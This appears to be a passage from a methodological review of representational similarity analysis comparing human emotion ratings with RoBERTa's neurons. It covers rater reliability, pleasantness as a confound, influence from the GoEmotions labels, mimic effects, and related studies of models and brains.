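The last two columns correlate perfectly, although no attribute is truly more important than another to people or to the model.

The rule holds only roughly for the emotion study, which used plain distances and Kendall's tau. The example also has to assume that noisier ratings select less useful neurons, because the study measures model importance by a drop in accuracy, not by a fit. This assumption is likely to hold. With accurate ratings, perhaps 3,000 of the 4,000 fairness neurons would track fairness, and removing them would lower accuracy by 6 points. With noisy ratings, only 1,500 might track it, and the drop might be nearer 3 points. But the assumption could fail, since neurons that match the noise by accident may still respond strongly to differences between emotions, and removing them could lower accuracy just as much.

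The reliabilities in the study may well differ a lot. Averaging over more raters cancels more noise, and if one rater's answers have reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r were .30 for pleasantness, the average of its thirty raters would have a reliability of .93. For fairness, with about eleven raters per emotion and a different event for each, r is probably lower. If it were .10, the average fairness rating would have a reliability of only .55. Li and colleagues checked the reliabilities but did not adjust either list of weights for them.

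In the example, unequal reliability produced a perfect correlation because the true weights were all the same. If the true weights vary, and the human ones have nothing to do with the model's, reliability has less influence. With the four reliabilities above, the expected correlation would be as follows:

| Standard deviation of the true weights, as a share of their average | Correlation due to reliability alone |
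|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 30% | .48 |
| 50% | .25 |
| 100% | .08 |

The value in the second row is very close to the .473 in the emotion study. However, two of the fourteen human weights were indistinguishable from zero, which suggests that the true weights vary by more than 30 per cent. Unequal reliability probably explains at most part of the correlation.

Other results in the study also suggest that reliability was not the main cause. If it were, the six appraisals should have done worst on both sides, because they had the fewest raters. But on each side, only one of the two attributes that failed was an appraisal, and the other had thirty raters. Noise is also an unlikely reason for the low human weight of other-relatedness, which failed on the human side. An earlier version of the preprint, *Human Emotion Knowledge Representation Emerges in Large Language Models* (2023), compared each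 attribute with a single matrix for RoBERTa that combined all its neurons. Other-relatedness had the highest tau of all, .260, compared with .221 for pleasantness and .068 for control. Very noisy ratings could not have fitted the model that well.

On the human side, researchers can correct for this by dividing each fit by its reliability. In the example, .285/.95 and .12/.40 both give .30, and the false pattern disappears. No such formula exists for accuracy drops. Researchers could instead make the reliabilities equal by using fewer raters for the better-measured attributes, then select the neurons again and repeat the ablations. With the figures above, averaging three of the thirty pleasantness raters would lower pleasantness's reliability to .56, about the same as fairness's. Recruiting more people for the appraisals would be better, because it wouldn't waste good data.

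A cheaper check is a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two lists agree once a third has been taken into account:

partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁₃r₂₃) / √[(1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²)]

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the human weights and model importance, and r₁₃ and r₂₃ are their correlations with reliability. If r₁₃ and r₂₃ were both .50, controlling for reliability would lower r₁₂ from .473 to about .30.

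Using the same ratings twice causes a second problem, which correcting for reliability does not solve. Suppose the people who rated fairness happened to rate pride as less fair than most people would, which puts it too far from joy. On the human side, this error raises the weight of fairness if people see pride and joy as dissimilar for some other reason. On the model side, it favours neurons that separate pride from joy. If those neurons help RoBERTa with its tasks, the same error raises both scores. Recruiting different raters for the two sides would prevent this, because the second group would make different errors. Splitting the existing raters instead would work poorly for the appraisals, because it would leave only five or six raters per emotion on each side.

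### One attribute behind fourteen

Now suppose that the ratings contain no noise, but people and the model both arrange emotions by pleasantness and nothing else. Ratings of the happy face then behave like a noisy measurement of pleasantness. If the ratings on the two attributes have a correlation of c, the same reasoning as before gives

fit of the attribute = c² × fit of pleasantness

With invented correlations, and the fit of pleasantness set to 1 on each side, the result is

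| Attribute | Correlation with pleasantness (c) | Fit, people | Fit, model |
|---|---|---|---|
| happy face | .95 | .90 | .90 |
| fairness | .80 | .64 | .64 |
| control | .50 | .25 | .25 |
| arousal | .20 | .04 | .04 |

The last two columns correlate perfectly, and would still do so if pleasantness fitted the model only half as well as it fitted people. The apparent agreement on fourteen attributes would come from a single agreement, about pleasantness. The other thirteen would follow from how the human raters associate each attribute with pleasantness, whatever the model had learned about faces, fairness or control. The model would have something in common with people, but much less than if both had the same attributes in the same proportions.

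The squaring doesn't depend on the normal distribution if researchers use centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common alternative to RSA. As *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) explains, CKA compares items by multiplying their values instead of taking distances. When each system has a single number per emotion, x in one and y in the other, both measured from their averages, its formula reduces to

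CKA = (Σxᵢyᵢ)² / (Σxᵢ² Σyᵢ²) = c²

*Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis* (Williams, 2024) shows that RSA and CKA are largely equivalent once RSA centres the data. Switching between them therefore wouldn't solve the problem, and could make it worse. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), a study of how people perceive scenes, compared the two measures across brain regions and found that they correlated .91. However, CKA gave higher values than ordinary RSA in one part of the visual system and lower values in another, which the study attributes to CKA's sensitivity to "low-dimensional, dominant components".

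Pleasantness is the obvious candidate for a dominant attribute, because the 27 emotions include many that are clearly pleasant and many that are clearly unpleasant. It can also appear under other names. In a brain-imaging experiment reported in *More than labels* (Lee and Satpute, 2024), 25 people rated ten emotion words, sometimes from pleasant to unpleasant and sometimes from good to bad. The two sets of ratings correlated at .99, even though an emotion can feel pleasant and still be bad to have. A study that listed them as separate attributes would have counted one attribute twice.

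Pleasantness can't account for everything in the emotion study, because other-relatedness fits RoBERTa's overall matrix better than pleasantness does. The appraisals are also less likely to all be stand-ins for pleasantness because Li and colleagues used a Varimax rotation, which keeps the six appraisals uncorrelated across the 299 recalled events. If the averages for the 27 emotions were uncorrelated too, the six values of c² could add up to no more than 1, so at most one appraisal could be a close stand-in for pleasantness. But the averages can be correlated even when the appraisals are uncorrelated across individual events, and the rotation did not cover the faces. Pleasantness could therefore still account for much of the correlation, with a few other attributes adding to it or reducing it.

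Unique weights would show whether only pleasantness matters. But if it does, both lists of unique weights would have one large number and thirteen zeros, and they would correlate perfectly because of that one attribute. Researchers would have to leave pleasantness out and see whether the weights of the other thirteen attributes still agree. In RoBERTa, they could first switch off the pleasantness neurons, then measure how much more accuracy the model loses when they switch off the remaining fairness neurons.

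A simpler test needs no language model. Researchers would calculate the tau between each attribute's matrix and the pleasantness matrix. These taus would be the weights of an imaginary model that represents only pleasantness, and researchers would then correlate them with the human weights. Li and colleagues report no such baseline, though their data would be enough to compute it. If the imaginary model's correlation were as high as RoBERTa's .473, RoBERTa's result would not be evidence that it weights the other attributes as people do.

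The baseline has an unfair advantage because it contains no noise from ablation, so a high baseline score would not prove that RoBERTa represents only pleasantness. The partial correlation between the human weights and model importance, controlling for the pleasantness-only list, is more informative. If the list correlated .80 with the human weights and .50 with model importance, controlling for it would reduce the correlation from .473 to about .14. If those correlations were .40 and .30, it would fall only to about .40.

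Lee and Satpute applied a control of this kind to brain activity. They located regions whose patterns of activity distinguished between the ten emotion words, then tested whether activity for a word in one session predicted activity for the same word in another, after controlling for its pleasantness and length. It did in 21 of 27 regions. Pleasantness therefore does not account for everything the brain represents about emotion words, even in people whose task was to rate it. Lee and Satpute had no arousal ratings to control for, so arousal could account for some of what remained.

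### Concreteness in German nouns

*The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (Iaia, Choksi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a single attribute, concreteness, can contribute to agreement between people and models. The study used 40 German nouns from one group of words with related meanings. Some were clearly concrete and some clearly abstract, and others varied in how common they are.

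Forty German speakers saw the nouns three at a time and picked the one least like the other two. Between them they judged all 9,880 possible sets of three, 247 each. Every pair of nouns appears in 38 of these sets, and the pair's similarity is the share of those 38 in which the participant picked the third noun. Nobody mentioned concreteness until after this task, when the same people rated each noun for it from 1 to 9.

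The five models were all fairly old. Two of them, fastText and word2vec, give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. For the other three, GPT-2 and two sizes of BERT, the researchers used only the initial list of numbers for each word, before the model processes its context. They correlated each model's dissimilarity matrix with people's, then removed concreteness from the model's lists and repeated the comparison. To remove it, they used 771 other nouns to learn how each number in a word's list changes with concreteness, and subtracted the predicted part from the lists for the 40 test words.

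Removing concreteness reduced the agreement by 20.6 per cent on average, and by 26 per cent in word2vec. Removing word frequency, length or spelling never reduced it by more than 7.6 per cent. Concreteness therefore contributed substantially to the agreement, and more than any other attribute the researchers tested.

Iaia and colleagues' figures do not support their further conclusion that people and models converge on concreteness "but not on other dimensions". If concreteness were the only thing a model shared with people, the agreement between them would equal the correlation between people's weights and concreteness, which was about .53, multiplied by the correlation between the model's weights and concreteness. The last column below gives that product.

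| Model | Agreement with people | Correlation with concreteness | Agreement expected from concreteness alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | .51 | .30 | .16 |
| word2vec | .53 | .28 | .15 |
| BERT large | .37 | .22 | .12 |
| BERT base | .24 | .16 | .08 |
| GPT-2 | .14 | .06 | .03 |

In every model, the actual agreement is at least twice what concreteness would produce. The models and people must share something else, which the researchers did not measure. With these nouns, the other attributes also had little chance to matter. For example, all the words in the main comparison had five to nine letters, so length could not have explained much.

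It is also uncertain whether the attribute is concreteness. For these nouns, concreteness correlated .93 with imageability, which is how easily a word brings a picture to mind. Removing imageability also reduced the agreement significantly in four of the five models, though by less than removing concreteness did.

The study also lets us check the rule that an imperfect measurement keeps a share of the fit equal to the square of its correlation with a better one. Iaia and colleagues also used concreteness ratings generated by a computer program, which correlated .86 with the participants' ratings. The automatic ratings should therefore keep .86², or 74 per cent, of the fit. The correlations with concreteness, summed over the five models, were 1.02 for the participants' ratings and .72 for the automatic ones, which is 71 per cent. The match is looser for individual models, but the example confirms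 that the same attribute can look more or less important to a model depending on how accurately people or programs have rated it.

Researchers could apply the removal procedure to the emotion study. They would estimate how each neuron's activation changes with pleasantness across the 27 emotions, subtract that part, and use the remaining activation to select neurons for the other thirteen attributes. If the lists still agreed after new ablations, pleasantness could not explain the agreement.

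### Human judgments on the model's side

RoBERTa's scores depend on the GoEmotions labels, which Li and colleagues used both to train the prompts that produce the activations and to decide which of the model's answers were correct. An attribute that influenced the people who labelled the comments could therefore seem important to RoBERTa because RoBERTa had learned to reproduce their labels.

The labels contain human knowledge about how emotions relate to one another. Demszky and colleagues found that labels for emotions that differ mainly in intensity, such as annoyance and anger, tended to be positively correlated, and that labels for pleasant and unpleasant emotions were negatively correlated. When they grouped the emotions by these correlations, the largest groups closely matched positive and negative sentiment. Their procedure may have encouraged this, because raters chose from a table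 that sorted the emotions by sentiment and by whether people usually direct them at something, as with disapproval, or simply feel them, as with joy. The table also showed an emoji for each emotion that had an obvious one. The instructions allowed raters to ignore the sorting.

The table resembles parts of the attribute list. Sentiment is close to pleasantness, and many emojis are simple drawings of facial expressions. Whether an emotion is directed at something is somewhat related to other-relatedness, the attribute that fitted RoBERTa best. Nobody has shown that the table made any of these attributes matter in the model, but it could have brought human knowledge of faces into a system that is supposed to have learned only from text. Raters on both sides of the comparison also read the same definitions of the emotions, because Li and colleagues took theirs from GoEmotions.

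This knowledge could reach the neurons through the prompts. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that prompts for similar tasks produce similar activations in RoBERTa. If raters applied "annoyance" and "anger" to mostly the same comments, the two tasks would be similar, and so would the activations. Only the prompt differed from one recording to the next. So, apart from random variation in training, RoBERTa's state for grief could differ from its state for joy only because human raters had applied the two labels to different comments.

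In the earlier version of the preprint, Li and colleagues nevertheless write that the structure "could spontaneously emerge from the emotion-independent pre-training". Their argument is reasonable. A prompt contains 76,800 adjustable numbers, about 0.06 per cent as many as RoBERTa has connection strengths. That is probably too few to teach the model what remorse is, so the prompt must largely draw on distinctions that RoBERTa already makes. But the labels still determine which distinctions it uses, and 76,800 numbers are more than enough to record that remorse is unpleasant.

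Some evidence comes from a comparison in the same version. The researchers correlated people's similarity judgments (from only fifteen participants at that stage) with three different matrices:

| Source of the distances | Used emotion labels? | Tau with people's judgments |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa's neurons, activated by the prompts | yes | .267 |
| the prompts alone | yes | .112 |
| GloVe word vectors | no | .046 |

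GloVe, an older method than RoBERTa, represents each word by the words that tend to appear near it, and the researchers trained it on Reddit comments. It is the only one of the three that never used the labels, and it agreed with people least. This is what we would expect if the labels supplied much of the human-like structure, but GloVe is also a much weaker system, and it represents the word "grief" rather than the task of detecting grief. The difference between the first two rows favours Li and colleagues. The labels shaped the prompts directly, yet agreement more than doubled once RoBERTa had processed the prompts, so RoBERTa's own connections seem to contribute something.

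One could test how much of the agreement comes from the labels by training the same prompts on a copy of RoBERTa whose connection strengths are random. This copy would receive all the information in the labels but would have learned nothing from text. If its weights agreed with people's as well as the real model's do, the labels would be enough to explain the agreement. However, a random network might fail to learn the tasks, in which case researchers would learn nothing from ablating its neurons.

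A second test uses the labels without the network. Demszky and colleagues have already calculated the correlation between the labels for every pair of emotions. Subtracting each correlation from 1 gives a dissimilarity matrix, and comparing that matrix with the fourteen attributes gives each attribute a weight based on the labels alone. Researchers could correlate these weights with the human weights, and use them in a partial correlation as they would the pleasantness-only list.

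Researchers could avoid the labels by testing RoBERTa on the task it originally learned, predicting hidden words. They would record its activations while it reads ordinary sentences about grief or joy. Then they would hide the emotion word in sentences such as "He cheated me and I felt angry" and measure how much less probable the word becomes when they remove the fairness neurons. Human judgments would still influence the result, because people wrote the text RoBERTa learned from, but the study set out to examine that influence. Labels collected for the purpose give the model human judgments more directly than everyday language does.

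With only fourteen attributes, statistics alone can't deal with all these confounds at once. A partial correlation that controlled for reliability, similarity to pleasantness and fit with the labels would need to reach .60 to be significant in a two-sided test, compared with .53 for a simple correlation. The confounds probably overlap, since pleasantness is both easy to rate reliably and prominent in the labels, so controlling for one would partly remove another. New raters and label-free activations would separate them better, because they would change how the two lists are produced instead of correcting them afterwards.

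## Can similarity patterns match when the features behind them differ?

Even with new raters and no emotion labels, a neuron could reproduce the distances between emotions in fairness without responding to fairness, by responding to something else that separates the same emotions. Researchers who compare artificial networks with brains face the same problem. Dujmović and colleagues tested how serious it is by building systems they knew to be different and checking whether RSA would make them look alike.

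### Two functions, two sets of objects

In the simplest of their four studies, which involves no training or brain data, each object is a point whose two coordinates stand for two of its features. One system compares objects by the straight-line distance between their points. The other compares them by the angle between the lines from the origin to their points, so it ignores how far the points are from the origin.

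Dujmović and colleagues applied both systems to two sets of 100 imaginary objects, with 50 objects scattered around each of two centres:

| Objects | Centres | Distance between centres | Angle between centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| birds and bicycles | (1, 8) and (8, 1) | 9.9 | 76° |
| dogs and airplanes | (1, 1) and (8, 8) | 9.9 | 0° |

With birds and bicycles, both systems place objects of the same kind close together and objects of different kinds far apart, so their matrices are highly correlated. With dogs and airplanes, the centres of the two kinds lie in the same direction from the origin, so the system that uses angles cannot separate them. The correlation is then low, even though neither system has changed.

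Dujmović and colleagues name two effects. In a mimic effect, two systems process their inputs very differently but end up with similar matrices. In a modulation effect, two different systems have similar matrices for one set of items and dissimilar matrices for another.

### A single pixel

The second study used VGG-16, a network that classifies images, and photographs from ten categories, such as airplanes, ships and dogs. The researchers first measured the distances between the categories in a normally trained network. They then added one pixel to every photograph, whose position indicated the photograph's category. They chose the positions so that the distances between them closely matched the distances in the normal network (a correlation above .90). For example, if ships were close to airplanes in the network, the ship pixel was close to the airplane pixel.

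Networks trained on the altered photographs learned to rely on the pixel. They classified new photographs perfectly when the pixel was there and did little better than chance when it was missing. Yet on photographs with the pixel, their RSA scores with the normal network were about as high as the scores between two normal networks. Other networks were trained on photographs where the pixel's position did not follow the normal network's distances. They relied on the pixel just as heavily, but their RSA scores with the normal network were much lower.

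The third study replaced the normal network with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques, which had looked at 3,200 images from eight categories. The researchers added a small white patch instead of a pixel and placed it according to the distances in the recordings. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the recordings as well as a normally trained network did. The monkeys had seen the images without patches, so the network matched their recordings by using a feature they had not seen.

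In both studies, the researchers arranged the pixel positions to produce a match, which nobody does with ordinary photographs. They therefore ran a fourth study in which they based the positions only on how categories fall into larger groups. The pictures showed human and animal faces and bodies, and natural and artificial objects. Without using brain data, the researchers placed pixels for living things closer to one another than to pixels for objects, and pixels for faces closer to one another than to pixels for bodies. Networks that relied on these pixels matched recordings from the human inferior temporal cortex as well as a normal network did, and networks with randomly placed pixels did significantly worse.

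Many real features follow such groupings. Dogs resemble cats more than they resemble ships in shape, colour and texture, so a system that used only texture could match one that used only shape. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that mistaking a high score for a shared mechanism is "not just possible but also probable". The fourth study shows that such mistakes are plausible, but the evidence does not show that they are probable. The researchers acknowledge that their results do not show that confounds produced the matches in earlier studies.

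Removing a pixel exposes the networks that rely on it, but other differences are harder to detect. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained networks on handwritten digits and used an extra training goal to change how the neurons grouped by what they responded to. RSA scores did not change significantly, but the altered networks differed from the others in how their neurons were connected and how well they handled unfamiliar kinds of images.

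### Pleasantness or fairness?

Emotions also fall into larger groups, most obviously pleasant and unpleasant ones. In the invented ratings below, a person again judges emotions by pleasantness alone, and a model separates them by fairness alone.

| Emotion | Pleasantness | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| love | 9 | 8 |
| pride | 8 | 7 |
| disappointment | 3 | 3 |
| anger | 1 | 1 |
| relief | 7 | 3 |
| nervousness | 3 | 6 |

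For love, pride, disappointment and anger, the two matrices agree on all fifteen orders, and tau is 1. If relief and nervousness replace love and disappointment, the matrices agree on seven orders and disagree on eight, and tau falls to −.07. People may feel relief when someone drops an unfair accusation, and nervousness before a fair exam. The perfect match for the first four emotions is a mimic effect, and the drop in tau when the emotions change is a modulation effect.

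Mimic effects can influence the .473 correlation in the emotion study, even though it is between weights rather than overall matrices. Li and colleagues chose the fairness neurons by comparing how far apart the emotions are in each neuron's activation with how far apart they are in fairness. Each neuron has only one activation per emotion, so any neuron that spaces out the 27 emotions in roughly the right way can qualify. It might instead respond to how often people complain when they feel each emotion. If switching off the neuron lowers accuracy, RoBERTa was using it, but not necessarily to represent fairness.

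Dujmović and colleagues recommend using RSA to compare data with matrices that express clear hypotheses, and the emotion study does this with a matrix of fairness ratings. They are mainly concerned about comparisons between two complex systems, where nobody knows which features produced either matrix. But a fairness matrix can test the fairness hypothesis only if rival hypotheses predict different distances.

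### Features that leave little trace

RSA can also make a feature seem less important than it is. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to answer two questions about rows of 32 digits, each 0 or 1. The easy question was whether one digit was a 1, and the hard question was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned to answer both perfectly, even for rows they had not seen.

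*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that gave two answers, one determined by an easy feature and the other by a hard one. Although the two features had equal roles, the easy one explained over 50 per cent of the variance in the activations in the layer just before the answers, and the hard one only around 5 per cent.

A simple calculation shows what this does to a dissimilarity matrix. Suppose that a difference in the easy feature adds 10 to the squared distance between two rows, a difference in the hard feature adds 1, and nothing else matters. If the two kinds of difference are equally common and unrelated, the network's squared distances have these correlations with the squared distances in networks that represent only one feature:

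easy feature only: 10 / √(10² + 1²) = .995

hard feature only: 1 / √(10² + 1²) = .10

RSA would suggest that the network hardly represents the hard feature, although it answers the hard question perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. Networks trained on both questions looked very similar to those trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Some networks trained on hard questions even looked more like networks trained on easy questions than like others trained on the same hard questions.

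Easy features explain more of the variance in a network's activity than hard ones, partly because networks learn them first. Training networks on the hard feature first narrowed this gap but did not close it. Another reason is that there are more ways to compute a hard feature, so its influence is spread over several patterns of activity, which can differ between networks. Features present in half of the training examples also explained more variance than equally difficult features present in a tenth of them.

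The direction of the bias isn't always predictable. In one experiment, some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. Some training settings also produced a slight bias towards hard features. A researcher therefore can't correct an RSA result just by assuming that it exaggerates the easy features.

In text, pleasantness is probably easier to detect than fairness. Words such as "wonderful" and "awful" often signal it, while fairness depends on who did what to whom and whether they deserved it. In Lampinen and colleagues' networks, even the neurons that carried information about the hard feature tended to respond more to the easy one. If RoBERTa is similar, a neuron could carry information about fairness even though its distances mostly follow pleasantness. Li and colleagues' method would then count it as a pleasantness neuron and might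 leave it on when testing fairness.

Ablation would not reveal the mistake. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers usually choose what to intervene on with tools such as regression or clustering, which are subject to the same biases. An intervention can confirm that the chosen neurons matter, but it doesn't show whether other neurons matter too.

### The same function with different distances

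Two systems can also do exactly the same thing and have different matrices. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, demonstrate this with four neurons that represent a direction, such as north or east. Each neuron has a preferred direction and responds to anything within 90 degrees of it. The preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, but the whole set can be turned by any angle φ. The distance between the activations for north and east is then

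distance = √(2 − 2 sin φ cos φ)

for φ between 0 and 90 degrees. If the neurons prefer exactly north, east, south and west, φ is 0 and the distance is 1.41, the same as the distance between north and south. If the set is turned by 45 degrees, the distance between north and east falls to 1, while north and south stay 1.41 apart. So one network's matrix shows that north is closer to east than to south, and the other's does not. Yet the next layer can recover the direction perfectly from either.

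The effect also occurred in networks that learned from images. The researchers trained 1,000 networks to compress and reconstruct rotated copies of a handwritten character. The more two networks differed in the angle φ, the lower the similarity of their representations as measured by CKA, a close relative of RSA (a correlation of −.91). But a network's angle was almost unrelated to how well it reconstructed the images (a correlation of .03). The effect shrinks when many neurons cover the same range of directions, although training can undo this by silencing neurons or making them duplicate one another.

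This result requires a task with a symmetry, where turning every input by the same angle leaves the task unchanged. Emotion tasks probably have no such symmetry. One could arrange emotions in a circle by pleasantness and arousal, but turning the circle might put fear where excitement had been, and a classifier has to tell those two apart. Symmetry is therefore unlikely to explain a mismatch between people and RoBERTa.

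Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on symmetry in the inputs. They studied networks with two layers of connections and no function such as GELU in between:

output = W₂W₁x

The hidden activations are W₁x. Now multiply them by any invertible matrix Q, and adjust the next layer to compensate:

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

A network's hidden activations can be linearly transformed without changing its output for any input, as long as the next layer reverses the transformation. But unless the transformation only rotates or reflects the activations, the distances between them can change. Suppose joy and sadness differ only by 2 on one neuron, while joy and excitement differ only by 1 on another. Multiplying the second neuron's activation by 10 and dividing the strength of its outgoing connections by 10 makes joy closer to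 sadness than to excitement, with no change in the output. Braun and colleagues found a solution to one task in which the hidden activations formed the shape of an elephant.

Similarity can track function in these networks only if something limits them to a single possible matrix. Braun and colleagues identify two constraints under which the training data fully determine the matrix. One requires the connection strengths to be as small as the task allows, and the other requires the hidden activations and outgoing connections to be jointly as small as possible. The two constraints generally lead to different matrices, so two networks with the same function may still not match perfectly.

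Braun and colleagues also found that networks are pushed towards such a solution when they must cope with noise in their connections, but not when they must only do well on new data or cope with noisy inputs. If every connection strength varies a little at random, the expected error grows with the size of the hidden activations and outgoing connections, so the networks most robust to this noise satisfy the second constraint. Experiments with ordinary nonlinear networks gave broadly similar results.

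Brains have noisy connections, and training methods often favour small connection strengths, so both people and RoBERTa could be under such constraints. But nobody has shown that RoBERTa is, and the exact results apply only to much simpler networks.

### Do hard tasks force agreement?

If the same function can have so many different matrices, it may seem surprising that networks and brains match so often. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the same easy features may dominate all the systems, or that there may be few representations that a learning system can reach and use efficiently.

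Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, develop a version of the more optimistic explanation. They start from the idea that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has and the more alike those solutions must be. For example, many networks could tell a black picture from a white one, but far fewer could recognise a thousand kinds of object.

Suppose a linear formula can convert one network's activations into the other's at two neighbouring layers. Between those layers, each network applies a nonlinear function to every neuron separately. If the two networks had divided the information among their neurons differently, this function would distort it differently, and a linear formula would no longer work at the next layer. Individual neurons must therefore correspond, apart from differences in scale. Yamins and Nayebi prove that

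share of neurons that correspond ≥ m / d

where d is the number of neurons in the layer and m is the smallest number that a network of this design needs there to solve the task. If a layer has 3,072 neurons and the task needs at least 2,000 of them, at least 65 per cent correspond. If the task needs only 30, the guarantee covers about 1 per cent.

A second theorem concerns networks with no redundant neurons. If two such networks agree at the last layer, they also agree at the earlier layers, except for a vanishingly rare set of connection strengths.

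The networks that relied on one pixel don't contradict this theory, because finding a pixel is an easy task and they failed at the hard one, classifying ordinary photographs. Yamins and Nayebi therefore advise neuroscientists to use demanding tasks with natural materials, since such tasks are less likely to have overly simple solutions. This is good advice, but controlled experiments are still needed because Dujmović and colleagues expect natural materials to contain unknown confounds.

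The emotion study does not clearly meet the theory's conditions. The theorems compare two networks that solve the same task, whereas RoBERTa answered questions about comments and people rated the similarity of words. The emotion tasks may also be too easy, since a model may need little more than phrases such as "sorry" and "my fault" to decide whether a comment expresses remorse. RoBERTa's accuracy of 68 per cent for realization doesn't show that this task is hard in the relevant sense, because the theory constrains networks that solve a task, and networks that often fail can do so in many different ways.

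However, RoBERTa learned its connections by predicting hidden words, not by doing the emotion tasks, which are much easier. Yamins and Nayebi expect language models to need a fairly large share of their neurons, because larger models keep getting better at prediction. Their theory could therefore help explain why two models trained to predict text resemble each other. It would apply to people only if human language learning involves a similar task.

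RoBERTa probably also has redundant neurons. The correlation in the emotion study was weaker when Li and colleagues removed only 1,500 neurons, possibly because redundant neurons made up for the loss. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that researchers still need to measure how hard real tasks are and how much redundancy networks and brains contain.

Even if all the conditions held, the two systems might not give attributes the same weight. Under the theory, the networks will have corresponding neurons, but not necessarily the same number of copies of each. If one network has ten copies of a pleasantness neuron and the other has one, pleasantness contributes ten times as much to squared distances in the first network as in the second. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that ordinary RSA scores can be low even for networks whose neurons correspond perfectly, and they propose ways to remove the effect of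 duplicates. Hard tasks alone therefore don't guarantee shared structure, which requires the same attributes in the same proportions.

### Choosing concepts that separate the attributes

Researchers can test for mimic effects by choosing concepts for which rival attributes predict different distances. Dujmović and colleagues recommend comparing systems on a wider variety of datasets and running experiments that manipulate one feature independently of others. In a later paper, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), they say such manipulation is necessary if researchers are to keep using RSA to compare networks with people.

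For emotions, researchers could collect ratings for a large pool of words, calculate the tau between every pair of attributes, and select words for which the taus are close to zero. In the earlier example, replacing two of the four emotions lowered the tau between pleasantness and fairness from 1 to −.07. But English has few words for, say, a pleasant feeling about something unfair, so short descriptions of situations would work better:

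| | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | You win because you played better. | You win because of a referee's mistake. |
| Unpleasant | You lose because the other side played better. | You lose because of a referee's mistake. |

If pleasantness matters most, the two wins should seem alike and so should the two losses. If fairness matters most, the two results that depend on a referee's mistake should seem alike. All four situations concern a game, so a difference in topic can't explain which ones seem alike. The wording would have to vary, though, or a model might group the two unfair results just because both descriptions mention a referee.

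The researchers should then test their conclusions on concepts they did not use to reach them, choosing ones whose attributes are related differently. A random held-out selection is not enough, because it usually contains the same confound. The networks that relied on a pixel classified new photographs perfectly as long as the pixel was there, and failed only when it no longer matched the category. For emotions, researchers could choose RoBERTa's fairness neurons using love, pride, disappointment, anger and other emotions for which fairness and pleasantness go together, then check whether the same neurons still follow fairness in the four situations above.

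Fourteen attributes make 91 pairs, and no set of 27 words is likely to separate them all. It would make sense to start with the pairs that overlap most, which probably include pleasantness and the happy face. This method can only separate attributes that someone has thought of, so an unlisted feature could still produce a match. Repeating the test with several different sets of situations would make that less likely, because the unlisted feature would have to correlate with fairness in every set.

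## Where do models and people agree and differ on other measures?

The emotion study tested only one model, from 2019, and its set of concepts could contain a hidden confound, so its results need checking against other concepts, models and methods. Later comparisons, which cover thousands of words, dozens of models and recordings of brain activity, suggest that models rate concepts much as people do, especially for pleasantness. They also suggest that models agree less with people about which attributes matter when comparing or describing concepts.

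### Asking a model and looking inside it

Researchers can ask a model to rate "flower" for pleasantness, using the same question they ask people. They can also give it three objects, ask which is the odd one out, and infer from many such choices which attributes the model relies on. Or they can record its activations while it processes text.

Prompted ratings show what information a model can give about an attribute when the question names it. Similarity choices come closer to human weights because the prompt doesn't specify which attributes to use. Activations show what information the model contains, whether or not it affects the model's answers.

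These methods can give different results for the same model. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, calculated the similarities between 48 objects first from two models' choices and then from their activations. The two sets of similarities correlated only .55 in Llama 3.1, a text model, and .38 in Qwen2-VL, which also accepts images. In Qwen2-VL, the similarities from choices correlated .70 with people's, but those from activations correlated only .42. Part of that gap may arise because the activations came from the part of the model that processes images, whereas the choices involved the whole model. For Llama 3.1, the correlations with people were .51 for choices and .49 for activations, so both matched people about equally well even though they did not match each other closely.

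### Pleasantness and arousal inside the models

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied the internal activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate". They then averaged its activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. The result was an "emotion vector" for each emotion, a list of numbers describing how its activations differ from the average.

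A principal component analysis found the main ways in which the vectors differ. The first component accounted for 26 per cent of the variance and the second for 15 per cent. Across the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, position on the first component correlated .81 with rated pleasantness, and position on the second correlated .66 with rated arousal. The 95 per cent intervals, calculated for this report from the published figures, are about .68 to .89 and .46 to .80, so both correlations are clearly above zero.

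The .81 and the 26 per cent measure something different from the .473 in the emotion study. The .81 means that the model orders emotions by pleasantness roughly as people do, so it shows agreement about ratings, not weights. The 26 per cent is closer to a measure of importance, but Sofroniew and colleagues give no human figure to compare it with.

They also don't find the result surprising. They expect much simpler language models might show similar structure, and they treat the correlations as a check that the vectors make sense. They were more interested in whether the vectors influence behaviour, which they tested by steering.

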